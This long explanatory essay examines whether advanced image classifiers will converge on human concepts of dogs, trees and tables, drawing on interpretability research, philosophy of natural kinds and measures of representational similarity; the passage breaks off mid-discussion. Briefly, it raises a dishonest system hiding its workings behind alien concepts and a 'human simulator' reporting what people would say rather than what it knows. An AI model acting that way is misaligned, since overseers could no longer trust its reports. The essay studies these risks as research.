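# Whether advanced AI systems converge on human-like representations of dogs, tables and trees

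## The argument and the words it uses

Image-recognition programs sort photographs into everyday categories such as dogs, tables and trees. They learn from examples, without anyone writing down what a dog looks like, so a program can identify almost every dog correctly while relying on properties of the picture that no person would think to mention. Will more capable programs identify dogs by features that people would recognise?

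The question comes up in AI safety because researchers hope to check what an AI system is doing by examining its internal workings, which they call interpretability. That gets harder if the system divides up the world in ways that match nothing in human thought. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a 2022 fellowship at the University of Chicago, gives a hopeful answer for ordinary things people can perceive and a gloomier one for much else. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do.) The essay has no byline, and the name DelRivo appears only in its file name. Open Philanthropy, which has funded the fellowship, describes it as a summer research programme for undergraduate and graduate students, focused on reducing existential risks.

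### One photograph, from pixels to "dog"

A computer represents a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn as a grid of coloured dots, with three numbers per dot for the amounts of red, green and blue. A small picture of 200 by 200 dots comes to 120,000 numbers. A classifier is a system that takes in those numbers and returns a category, here "dog" or "not a dog", usually with a score.

Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that classifies images, but people can set up a neural network that learns to do it. Chris Olah, who has spent most of his career studying the insides of image classifiers, makes this point in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some more weight than others, and passes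 on a result. The weights start out random, so the untrained network's label for a photo of a retriever is a guess.

Training sets the weights. An algorithm feeds the network a photograph whose correct label is known, measures how far off the score was, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with a very large number of photographs. No one tells the network about ears or fur, and training keeps whatever lowers the error.

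Networks can also be trained on targets other than labels. OpenAI trained a model called CLIP to match pictures with their captions, and Olah says in the interview that its later layers contained neurons unlike any his team had seen in ordinary classifiers. One of them responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow" and "banana". What a network learns to detect therefore depends on what it is trained to do as well as on what is in the pictures.

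A feature is a property of the input that the system detects and uses. In the retriever photograph, the candidates include the outline of the body, the floppy ears, the texture of the coat, the green of the lawn, since dogs in photographs often stand on grass, and possibly a pattern of pixels too faint for a person to notice. Researchers can easily misidentify which feature a neuron detects. Olah gives the example of a researcher who mistakes a neuron for a golden retriever detector when it detects a single feature, U-shaped floppy ears, on several kinds of dog.

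As the photograph passes through the network, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activity of its neurons. That list is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. In one sense, a network treats two pictures as similar when their lists are close together. If the same retriever is photographed on a beach, a classifier that relies on ears and outline will produce a list close to the first one. A classifier that relies heavily on the lawn will produce a more distant list and may well miss the dog.

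### Where the essay expects alien concepts

The essay's argument starts with goals. An AI system built to make as many paperclips as possible can pursue that goal only if something in its model of the world represents paperclips. If the system later reorganises that model, the goal may no longer correspond to anything in it. In the essay's worst case, a system with carefully specified safety properties stops believing that human beings exist. The author calls this an ontological shift, a change in which classes of things the system takes to exist, rather than just learning that a particular dog, Fido, exists. Alien concepts would also make a system harder to inspect and help a dishonest one hide what it is doing. The author compares this to a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and has to explain how they work.

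Three pressures, on the author's account, push a system towards concepts that people lack:

- Reality underdetermines concepts. There may be many workable ways to carve up the world, and people's own way reflects their needs and the build of their brains.
- Better concepts may exist for a given task, and a system that has to do the task well may find them.
- The world may at bottom be very unlike the picture people have of it, so that a more accurate model drifts away from theirs.

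The author distinguishes the last two because a concept can be more useful even if talk of how the world "really" is makes no sense. A concept's usefulness also depends on how much computation it requires. Nobody calculates the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics, because classical mechanics gives a good enough answer with far less work. But a new mathematical concept can also make a hard problem easy, and the author expects the resources needed to develop and use new concepts to matter less as systems become more advanced.

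The strength of these pressures depends on the kind of concept, and the essay distinguishes three kinds. Theoretical concepts are those of mathematics and fundamental physics. The author thinks alien concepts are very likely here, because people themselves keep replacing their theoretical concepts with more useful ones, and a system past human level would presumably continue to do so. Specialised concepts are those that people make up for a purpose, like the pawn in chess. A pawn is a role that the rules create, not a particular piece of wood, and nobody would come up with it without already having the game in mind. An advanced system would have its own purposes and domains, and the author expects it to invent concepts to suit them, with no pull towards human ones.

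Perceptual concepts apply directly to things that people perceive. The author includes kinds (tables, chairs, trees, food), simple qualities (round, straight, coloured) and individuals (this person, this diamond). Dogs belong among the kinds, and the author thinks a drift into alien concepts is unlikely for this class. Part of the support is historical. People today have different concepts of fundamental physics from the ancient Greeks, but much the same concept of a dog. This is suggestive but not very strong evidence about machines, because the Greeks had the same eyes and brains as people now, while a machine takes in pictures as grids of numbers.

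### The curve that the essay answers

The author resists a view that, in the case of dogs, takes the form of a graph. It reached AI safety readers through Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post written after long exchanges with Olah, who was then leading an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warns that the whole post is his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of them at the time.

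The graph plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. Very simple models are easy to interpret, since anyone can read off what a linear regression does with its inputs. Interpretability then falls as models get stronger. Hubinger gives Olah's explanation: a model of middling strength lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs, so it uses confused approximations. With more strength, the concepts become crisp and the curve rises again. The post's evidence is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less powerful image classifier. The curve peaks around human-level performance, then drops again as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but "now quite alien".

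Olah has put little weight on the graph. Replying to a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he wrote that he had drawn it for a talk in about 2017, from a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He did think there was some sort of trend behind it, based on his impressions rather than anything systematic. In his view, a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand when it has no intermediate layer, and very hard once a single one is added. He found large networks of the type used for images perhaps slightly easier than that, AlexNet noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still.

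He also offered other explanations for the pattern. Networks trained on easy image datasets may memorise quirks of the data, which could make their features harder to read. Weaker networks may pack several features into each neuron, which researchers call superposition, so that their concepts appear confused even though they are sound. Or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. In the same post Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists for language models, because the smallest ones were fairly easy to interpret.

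Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Hubinger's post, found the image-classifier evidence weak for a different reason. The classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but it is hard to reason about those concepts with confidence without knowing how a network builds them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a given neuron, they get bizarre pictures that don't resemble anything. Filan adds that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to recover from the system that uses it. People's own concepts are an example, since a neuroscientist can't identify them from the wiring of a brain.

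Filan's second point is important for what follows because the graph's vertical axis is ease of interpretation, while the essay's claim is about which concepts a system has. A network could use exactly the features people use for dogs but store them in a form that nobody can untangle. Also, every model on Olah's list falls before the curve's second drop. That drop, into alien concepts, was a conjecture about systems that did not yet exist.

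It is also not obvious what would count as alien. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked where on the graph the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero would fall. Olah answered that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He added that the same is true of ordinary vision models until one has spent a lot of time on them. From models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, he had learned more than he ever needed to know about telling types of dog apart. If an alien concept is strictly one that matches no concept people have, some of those dog features were alien until Olah learned them. He pictures the concepts in the graph's final drop similarly, as extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but increasingly hard to absorb. A footnote in Hubinger's post describes a milder oddity, which is that some image networks detect left-facing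 and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. Few people would describe their own recognition of dogs that way, but the method is easy to understand.

### The argument in steps

The essay's answer to the curve is that the second drop does not happen for perceptual concepts. The author imagines a weak system that classifies dogs by confused abstractions and a better one that has picked up features similar to those people learn, which the author says seems to be the pattern in much current image recognition. What will the next system in line do? The reply is hedged: "at the limit, there might not be a better way to predict classificatory membership" than by the features people use. Membership means whether a given thing belongs to the kind, and the limit is the point at which no further data or capability would improve the prediction. The essay doesn't number its steps, but the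 argument comes to this:

1. The system already picks out the kind robustly.
2. More capable systems move towards the features that best predict membership in the kind.
3. At the limit, no features predict membership better than the ones people use.
4. So the system's representation of the kind does not become alien as the system becomes more capable.

The author explicitly presents step 1 as a condition. The argument applies only to systems that sort things into dogs and non-dogs, so a system that never does this is not a counterexample. The essay does not claim that every learner will arrive at the concept of a dog. That claim would be closer to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the essay mentions separately and which holds that the world itself leads very different learners to the same concepts.

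The argument depends on what "robustly" means, and the essay doesn't define it. On the weakest reading, the classifier is right about photographs much like those in its training. Many systems meet that standard, including some that detect the lawn in a photograph rather than the dog. A stronger reading requires the classifier to recognize the retriever on a beach, in fog or in a pencil drawing. The most demanding reading requires it to agree with people about every possible image, including images designed to fool it. It is doubtful that any existing system meets that condition, and the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, at least about how the system classifies images.

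Any of steps 1 to 3 could be false. Step 1 is false of a classifier that relies on a shortcut, a feature such as the lawn that predicts "dog" in the training photographs but not elsewhere. Step 2 is false if capable systems use features that take little computation and work well enough, and use their extra capability for something else. Step 3 is false if some property that people can't see or don't use predicts category membership better than ears, outline and coat do. Adversarial images, which are pictures slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier misjudges them, make that possibility hard to dismiss.

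Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose two quite different sets of features predict dogs equally well, and people use only one of them. Step 3 is then true, because no features predict better than the human ones, but a system could still learn the other set. The argument works only if the human features predict better than all others, or if a learner would prefer them to equally good ones. Whether the human features are even among the best depends on what makes the retriever a dog, which could be how it looks to people or something about the animal that a photograph may not show.

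## What makes something a dog, a tree or a table

A golden retriever is a dog because its parents were dogs. Domestic dogs descend from ancient wolves, and an animal born into that line is a dog even if it has three legs and no fur. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* classes dogs, trees and tables as perceptual concepts, but of the three, only dogs are a category in which ancestry determines what belongs.

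A tree is a plant with a tall, long-lived stem that holds itself up and lifts the leaves into the light. Many separate groups of plants evolved this form. Apple trees belong to the same family as strawberries, and palms are more closely related to grasses than to oaks, so any branch of the evolutionary tree that contains all trees also contains strawberries and grasses.

A table is a flat surface that somebody made at a convenient height for putting things on, and that people use that way. Tables don't share an ancestry or a way of growing, and they can be steel, glass or stone, with four legs or one.

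A photograph shows some of these facts better than others. A dog's ancestry isn't visible, but the genes it inherits shape its ears, muzzle and coat, so its appearance is good evidence of its descent. A tree's growth form is mostly visible, although the picture may not show how tall the plant is or what its trunk is made of. The viewer has to infer what a table is for from its shape and any plates and chairs in the picture.

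Tables are also hard to place in the essay's scheme. People recognise them by sight, which makes the concept perceptual, but they have the concept because of what they do with tables. A creature that never sat down to eat or write would have little reason to group them. The author counts the chess pawn as a specialised concept because its purpose comes first, and much the same seems true of tables. Of the three examples, the concept of a table seems the least likely to be shared by very different learners, though the essay's argument is only about systems that already pick out the kind.

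### What holds a kind together

Philosophers call a kind natural if the grouping reflects the structure of the world rather than people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the metal zinc as an example. It contrasts zinc with groupings such as altars and culinary vegetables, which are not arbitrary but do reflect human interests. Tables are like altars in this respect, but dogs and trees are harder to classify. Some philosophers require that natural kinds never shade into one another, just as no atom falls between chlorine, with 17 protons, and argon, with 18. Dogs and trees fail that test, because dogs interbreed with wolves and no sharp line separates a large shrub from a small tree.

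Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, began by asking what tends to confirm an induction, meaning a generalisation from observed cases to new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer was that one case supports a conclusion about another when the two are similar, or of the same kind. People are born with a sense of similarity, and natural selection gives some reason to think that it matches real similarities in nature. But it can mislead. For example, things of the same colour seem strongly alike to people, but scientists find no deep similarity among them.

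Quine thought that people's standards of similarity change as they learn more. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes a move away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards set by scientific theory. Zoologists can compare two animals by how recently they shared an ancestor instead of by how similar they are. Biologists made a change like this with vertebrates, grouping them first by the spinal column and later by common descent.

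This complicates the essay's historical claim that people today have much the same concept of a dog as the ancient Greeks. Someone who sorts animals by sight and someone who sorts them by descent may agree on nearly every dog they meet, yet disagree about what makes an animal a dog. If Quine is right about where inquiry leads, a more capable learner might keep the category but stop relying on appearance.

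The philosopher Richard Boyd offered an account that gives more weight to appearance. He argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because something causes them to. He called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with a body that keeps its temperature steady. His main example was biological species. Animals in a species exchange genes, develop in similar ways and face similar pressures from their surroundings, and these processes make large departures from the usual pattern rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with human height. A few people grow past 2.5 metres, but such growth usually comes with serious disorders that make them less likely to have children, so very tall people remain rare.

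No property in the cluster has to be present in every member, so a dog can lack a tail, a bark or a leg. But because the properties have common causes, a few of them are good evidence for the rest, including hidden ones. Someone who recognises a dog by its outline can make a fair guess about its teeth, diet and how it reproduces. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar view, in which categories such as "dog", "water" and "hurricane" are more useful than "round and green things" because they track real similarities and so support inferences.

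Boyd's clusters are probably the best reason to expect ears, outline and coat to remain useful to any learner that deals with dogs. But when so many properties occur together, a few that people never notice might identify dogs just as well.

The account covers trees less clearly. Their common problem of holding leaves high above the ground might count as a shared cause. But the philosopher Carl Craver doubts that nature alone determines when two mechanisms are of the same kind. An oak thickens its trunk by adding rings of wood and a palm doesn't, so somebody has to decide whether their mechanisms are of the same kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object more generally that Boyd's theory neglects many kinds.

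The philosopher John Dupré accepts such cases more readily. He argues that there are countless legitimate ways to sort the world, and that everyday and scientific groupings often cut across each other. Florists count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. On this view, "tree" names a real group even though it is useless for tracing descent.

Psychologists have asked which categories people find most natural to use. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, proposed that people favour a "basic level", the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. Chairs have a lot in common with each other, but pieces of furniture in general don't. Kitchen chairs have slightly more in common than chairs in general, but they share most of it with other chairs, so the narrower name tells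 you little more.

To test this, the researchers gave 200 psychology students the names of things at three levels, such as furniture, table and kitchen table. The students had 90 seconds per name to list attributes, and the researchers counted only the attributes listed by at least six of the 20 students who saw that name. Furniture had three such attributes, while tables, lamps and chairs averaged nine. After seven other people checked the lists for accuracy, furniture had none and the average for tables, lamps and chairs fell to seven.

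For these students, "tree" was the basic category. The checked lists had 10 attributes for "tree" and an average of only 11 for maple, birch and oak. The researchers had expected those three to be basic, because anthropologists had evidence that the first plant names to appear in a language are at about that level. The researchers excluded "animal" because people commonly use the word to mean "mammal", so the experiment didn't include dogs.

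In another experiment, students described the movements they make when they interact with each thing. They agreed on one movement for furniture and an average of 11.7 for its basic-level members, such as tables and chairs, but on eight for "tree" and only six for maple, birch and oak. Categories such as "table" and "chair" are therefore united partly by the movements people make when using their members. A system that learns only from photographs has no direct access to those movements.

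Rosch and colleagues believed that basic categories follow the way attributes cluster in the world, but they asked whether a fish specialist would treat trout and salmon, rather than fish, as the basic level. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found something close to this. Within their own field, experts used narrower names as often as basic ones and sorted things into the narrower categories just as quickly. In this respect, an image classifier that learns to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog is more like a dog breeder than a non-expert. It can make distinctions that most people don't, but its concepts may still be ones that some people have.

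### What the thing is and what people would call it

A classifier learns to predict a target from its input. Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the best prediction depends on how the training scores errors. If all mistakes are scored equally, the best answer for a photograph is the most probable label given its pixels. This doesn't settle whether the label should record what the thing is or what people would call it. The two are the same for a retriever on a lawn, but they can differ in other cases.

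| Thing | What it is | What people would probably call it from a photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf-dog hybrid | Part wolf and part dog by descent | "Dog" or "wolf", depending on its build and the setting |
| Realistic robot dog | A machine | "Dog", if the likeness is good enough |
| Palm | A tree by its growth form, though its trunk isn't wood in the botanist's strict sense | "Palm tree" |
| Bonsai | A tree that a grower keeps small by pruning | "Bonsai", or just "tree" if the pot is out of the frame |
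| Crate used as a table | A crate by its making, a table by its use | "Crate" in a warehouse, perhaps "table" with a lamp on it |

If a system's target is what a thing is, a DNA sample is a better predictor than the visible features people use. A robot dog has no DNA. A wolf-dog hybrid's DNA can show roughly how much of its recent ancestry is wolf, while its appearance may not, since some huskies look very much like wolves. A system that has only photographs must still judge ancestry from looks.

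A DNA sample is almost useless for predicting what people would call an animal from its photograph. They see only the photograph and judge by the ears, outline, coat and background, so once a system accurately models how those features affect their answers, the genome adds almost nothing.

DNA matters less for trees and tables, even when the goal is to determine what the thing is. It can identify a bonsai as a juniper, but not establish whether it is a tree, because some junipers grow as trees and others as low shrubs. The crate's DNA would show only what wood it is made of.

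People would change some of their answers if they knew more. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined animals that look exactly like tigers but turn out to be reptiles, and argued that we would say they were not tigers. Presumably most people would also take back "dog" if they learned that the animal in the photograph was a robot. So "what people would call it" is an incomplete standard unless it specifies what those people know. For dogs, people's answers should get closer to what the thing is as they learn more about it. For the crate, there may be no hidden fact to discover, and two people who know everything about it could still disagree about whether it is a table.

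The essay asks in passing whether an AI system that answers questions about what it knows is using "a direct translator or a human simulator". A direct translator puts the system's own knowledge into words people understand, while a human simulator works out what a person would say. If the system has worked out that the dog in the picture is a robot, a direct translator would report a robot, but a human simulator would report a dog if the likeness would have fooled a person.

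People also often disagree about what to call a thing. *To See Like a Human* (Beck, 2021) describes a Princeton team that collected 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 images in ten categories, about 50 per image. The team then trained networks on the spread of answers for each image, so the target for a blurry animal might be 70% deer instead of simply "deer". These networks classified images more as people do and coped better with tiny changes that mislead ordinary classifiers.

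Joshua Peterson, one of the researchers, told Beck that even a perfect model should be confused, because the world is confusing. He is right about people's judgments, but those need to be treated separately from what the animal is. A deer in a blurry photograph is still entirely a deer, and the 70% measures the viewers' uncertainty, whereas a hybrid with 70% dog ancestry really is in between, even in a sharp photograph.

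### Mistakes in the labels

Image datasets usually record what people called things. ImageNet's creators searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched, but some of the pictures in the dataset don't match their category.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. That means about 3,000 of the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to score classifiers are mislabeled. They used an algorithm to flag labels that looked wrong given a trained model's predictions, then asked people to check them. Across the ten datasets they examined, people confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimate is a minimum because the method can miss errors that the algorithm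 doesn't flag.

A classifier with a perfect score on the original labels would have to mislabel those photographs just as the labellers did. If a worker clicked the wrong button, a classifier can't detect that from the image, so its best guess is still the correct label. But if workers regularly confuse two similar breeds of dog, a classifier can learn to confuse them too, and its score will improve.

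Northcutt and his co-authors found signs of this when they compared two networks of the same design, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. The larger network did better on the original labels. On corrected labels, however, the smaller one would do better if the share of originally mislabelled images in the test were just six percentage points higher. They suggested that larger networks learn more of the pattern in the labelling errors. On the mislabelled images, the extra capacity had led the network to reproduce people's wrong labels more often instead of identifying the objects correctly.

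A classifier can also be right when it disagrees with a label. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) checked by hand every remaining supposed mistake made by a few of the best ImageNet models and concluded that nearly half were not mistakes.

### Pigeons and containers

If the world makes some categories easy to find, animals very unlike people should be able to learn them. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) tested this with photographs in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*. In one experiment, the pigeons had to tell pictures with trees from pictures without them. In the others, the target was water, from oceans to puddles, or one particular woman. Pecking sometimes earned food when the picture contained the target, but never otherwise.

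The pigeons learned all three and sorted new photographs about as well as the ones they had trained on, so they hadn't just memorised the pictures. No simple cue explained the results for trees either, since some trees were bare or only partly visible, and some pictures without trees were full of greenery.

These results are good evidence that a very different brain can learn to recognise trees by sight, but weaker evidence that pigeons share the human concept of a tree. People chose the categories and controlled the food, much as they supply labels to a classifier, so the birds may never have grouped trees together unprompted. Freiesleben distinguishes between the things a concept applies to and the tasks it enables whoever has it to perform. The pigeons could tell trees from other things, but they showed only one narrow case of such a task. None of the three targets was an artefact, so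 the experiments provide no evidence about tables.

In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinian Spanish to name 60 artefacts, all ordinary containers such as bottles and jars, and to sort them by similarity. The three groups of speakers largely agreed about similarity but named the containers quite differently. The most common names divided the containers into seven groups in English, five in Mandarin and fifteen in Spanish.

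So people can see much the same resemblances among artefacts and still group them under different names. For containers at least, the correct name depends on the language, and a system that learned only from English captions would learn the English boundary between "jar" and "bottle". Tables may well be named more uniformly across languages than containers, but the study gives a reason not to assume so.

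Names for living things appear to be more regular. Tversky and Hemenway write that research in several fields has found regularities in classification across languages and linked them to structure in the perceived world. Much of that research concerns plants and animals. But the anthropologist Brent Berlin, whose work Rosch and colleagues discuss, found the natural groupings of plants at the level of oak and maple, so his evidence supports a shared concept of an oak better than a shared concept of a tree.

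## What it means for two systems to share a representation

Herrnstein's pigeons sorted photographs of trees much as the experimenters would have, but they may have used features that no person would. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* infers from a system's correct sorting that its representation isn't alien, but a system can resemble people in several ways that fall between the two.

### Five kinds of likeness

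Two systems might count as sharing a representation if they give the same answers, make the same mistakes, rely on the same parts of an image, treat the same things as similar, or ignore the same changes. These standards are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

Two classifiers can agree on most photographs without making any of the same mistakes. Suppose each judges whether the same 1,000 photographs show a dog, and each gets 960 right. If they have no errors in common, they still give the same answer on 920. One might miss dogs in fog, for example, while the other misses dogs in drawings.

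Systems can also make the same mistakes for different reasons. A classifier that looks for a dog's eyes and one that looks for its muzzle will both miss a dog photographed from behind. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give the example of quicksort and mergesort, algorithms that sort a list by different steps but always return the same result.

Researchers can check more directly which parts of an image matter. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 500,000 maps of the regions people attend to, which researchers compare with similar maps for a model. But two systems can rely on the same region and use different features of it. If two classifiers both rely on a dog's coat, one may use its colour and the other its curl. The first will place a black poodle close to a black Labrador, while the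 second will place it close to a white poodle.

Even two systems that find the same photographs similar may disagree about stranger pictures. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a real photograph did. Later layers then respond to the two pictures in nearly the same way. The researchers asked people to sort the altered pictures into 16 categories. People did little better than chance on pictures matched at the last layers of any of the ten standard vision models tested, and many of these pictures looked like noise.

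Three of those models had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well models predict brain responses, so a model can do well on a comparison with brains and still ignore differences that are enormous to a person. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether models and people find the same things similar.

Feather and colleagues tested only for changes that people notice but that don't affect a model's response. Adversarial images involve the reverse, changes that people ignore but that alter a model's response. Two systems are indifferent to the same changes only if no change affects one system but not the other.

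A model that does well on one of these standards does not reliably do well on the others. Ahlert and colleagues compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of likeness to people or other primates, some based on behaviour and some on brain recordings. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on every measure. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, the match between attention maps had no significant correlation with any other measure. With so few models and a strict threshold for significance, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship there. Some of the measures may also be poor, but calling a model "human-like" still means little without naming the measure.

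### Counting shared mistakes

Two accurate systems will agree on most images just because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. They calculate it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems are each right on 90% of images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they will agree by chance on 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Both are then wrong on 5% of images, which is half of each system's mistakes. Kappa would be 1 if they shared all their mistakes and about −0.11 if they shared none, since they would then agree on only 80% of images.

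"Agreement" here means only that both systems are right or both are wrong. If one calls a dog a cat and the other calls it a car, the formula counts that as agreement.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that if kappa is zero, the two systems aren't using the same strategy. That seems too strong for people, who sometimes make mistakes because they blink or press the wrong key. It makes more sense to compare a network's consistency with people to people's consistency with each other, which is well below 1. On one set of altered pictures, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network.

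Error consistency also requires the systems to make mistakes. If both were perfect, chance agreement would be 100% and the formula would divide by zero. This is why the researchers used silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and showed them to people for only a fifth of a second. The need for mistakes also makes the measure awkward for testing the essay's claim about the limit, because the better a system gets at recognising dogs, the harder the pictures have to be to produce mistakes to compare.

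### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems' internal states without relying on their mistakes. Those states have no common units. A network layer might produce 2,000 numbers for a photograph of a dog, and nobody can say which brain cell corresponds to the 57th. In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed comparing how two people represent an object by comparing its position in each person's space of possible brain states, and *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* treats the debate over this proposal as part of RSA's history. RSA measures the distances between different objects' positions within each system and compares those distances across systems, so the positions themselves don't have to be matched.

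Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use a standard version of the procedure:

1. Present the same set of pictures to both systems.
2. Record each system's response to each picture as a list of numbers.
3. For every pair of pictures, calculate how different a system's two responses are. Mehta and Bonner use one minus the correlation between the two lists.
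4. Arrange the results in a grid, called a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column per picture.
5. Rank the pairs in each system's grid from most to least alike, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

This invented example ranks the six possible pairs of four pictures (a dog, a wolf, a tree and a table) from 1, the pair a system treats as most alike, to 6, the pair it treats as least alike.

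| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog–tree | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Dog–table | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wolf–tree | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Wolf–table | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tree–table | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation is 1 − 6S / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and S is the sum of the squared differences between each pair's two ranks. Each model's ranking differs from people's by a swap of two neighbouring ranks, so S is 2 and the correlation with people is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94, for both models.

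But the models differ from people in different ways. In Model A, the wolf is closer to the tree than the dog is, perhaps because the model learned from photographs of wolves in forests. Model B treats the tree and the table as the most similar pair because both are wooden. A reader couldn't tell from the two scores alone which model is influenced by backgrounds and which by materials.

A high score can also result from the choice of pictures. If every dog and wolf in the test stands on grass and every table is in a kitchen, a system that detects only backgrounds may produce much the same grid as one that detects the shapes of animals. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn against concluding from a high score that two systems work in the same way.

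Low scores can mislead too. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that two systems can have exactly the same features but very different grids if they have different numbers of copies of each feature. For example, a network might have one unit that detects animals and one that detects wood. Adding a hundred copies of the wood unit gives the network no new information, but it makes an object's material dominate the distances.

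Difficult features can have the opposite problem and barely affect measured similarity. In experiments with small networks, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even appeared less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) derives a related result mathematically for a simplified type of network. Networks that compute the same function can have many different patterns of similarity, and RSA reliably tracks the function only when further constraints allow just one pattern.

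RSA is better at describing how a system arranges a particular set of pictures than at identifying which features produced the arrangement. The essay's claim is about features, so even a high RSA score would support it only indirectly.

### The THINGS data

To use RSA with human judgments, researchers need to measure how similar many objects seem to people. People use rating scales differently, so the THINGS dataset uses an odd-one-out task instead of ratings. A person sees three photographs, say of a dog, a wolf and a table, and picks the one least like the others. Choosing the table implies that the person finds the dog and the wolf the most similar pair. According to Mehta and Bonner, the data contain about 4.7 million trials from about 12,000 people and cover 1,854 object concepts.

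The data cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly one billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854. Researchers fill in the rest by calculating a map, in which each object has a list of 66 numbers. They treat two objects as similar to the extent that the same numbers are high for both. An algorithm adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The link between similarity and choice is a formula that Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, also use for neural networks. In its simplest form, the probability that someone picks the table is

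exp(dog–wolf similarity) / [exp(dog–wolf similarity) + exp(dog–table similarity) + exp(wolf–table similarity)]

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. If the dog–wolf similarity is 3 and the other two are 1, the formula predicts that people will pick the table about 79% of the time.

People don't fully agree on these choices. In a separate test, about 30 people judged each of the same 1,000 triplets, and the majority answer of the others predicted a given person's choice 67.8% of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The practical maximum for a model is therefore about 68%, so a score of 60% is fairly close to it.

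The data are less informative about what makes something a dog. The photographs come from a standard set with one picture per concept. The map can therefore show that people put dogs nearer to wolves than to tables, but not which features they use to recognise a new dog or where they draw the line between dogs and wolves. People may also go by facts they can't see in the picture, such as that dogs are pets. A model could match the whole map and still rely on a lawn in the background to tell whether a photograph contains a dog.

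### When fitting favours the wrong model

A network's own similarities usually predict people's choices only moderately well. The 20 vision models that Avitan and Golan tested on THINGS had accuracies ranging from 37% to 54%. Researchers often improve the predictions by fitting the model to human data. They learn weights that mix the network's features into new ones, then calculate similarities from those. With the most flexible fitting, accuracy rose to between 51% and 60%.

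The model with the best fitted score may not be the one most like people. Avitan and Golan tested whether the best score identifies the right model in a setting where they knew the answer. They fitted each of the 20 models to about 4.5 million human judgments and added enough randomness to match how much people disagree. Then they used one model at a time to generate artificial choices in place of the human ones, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the model that had generated them scored best.

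They ran 600 of these simulations for each of 18 dataset sizes. With a few thousand triplets, the model that had produced the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, which is typical of smaller experiments, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP repeatedly ranking first on data that other models had produced.

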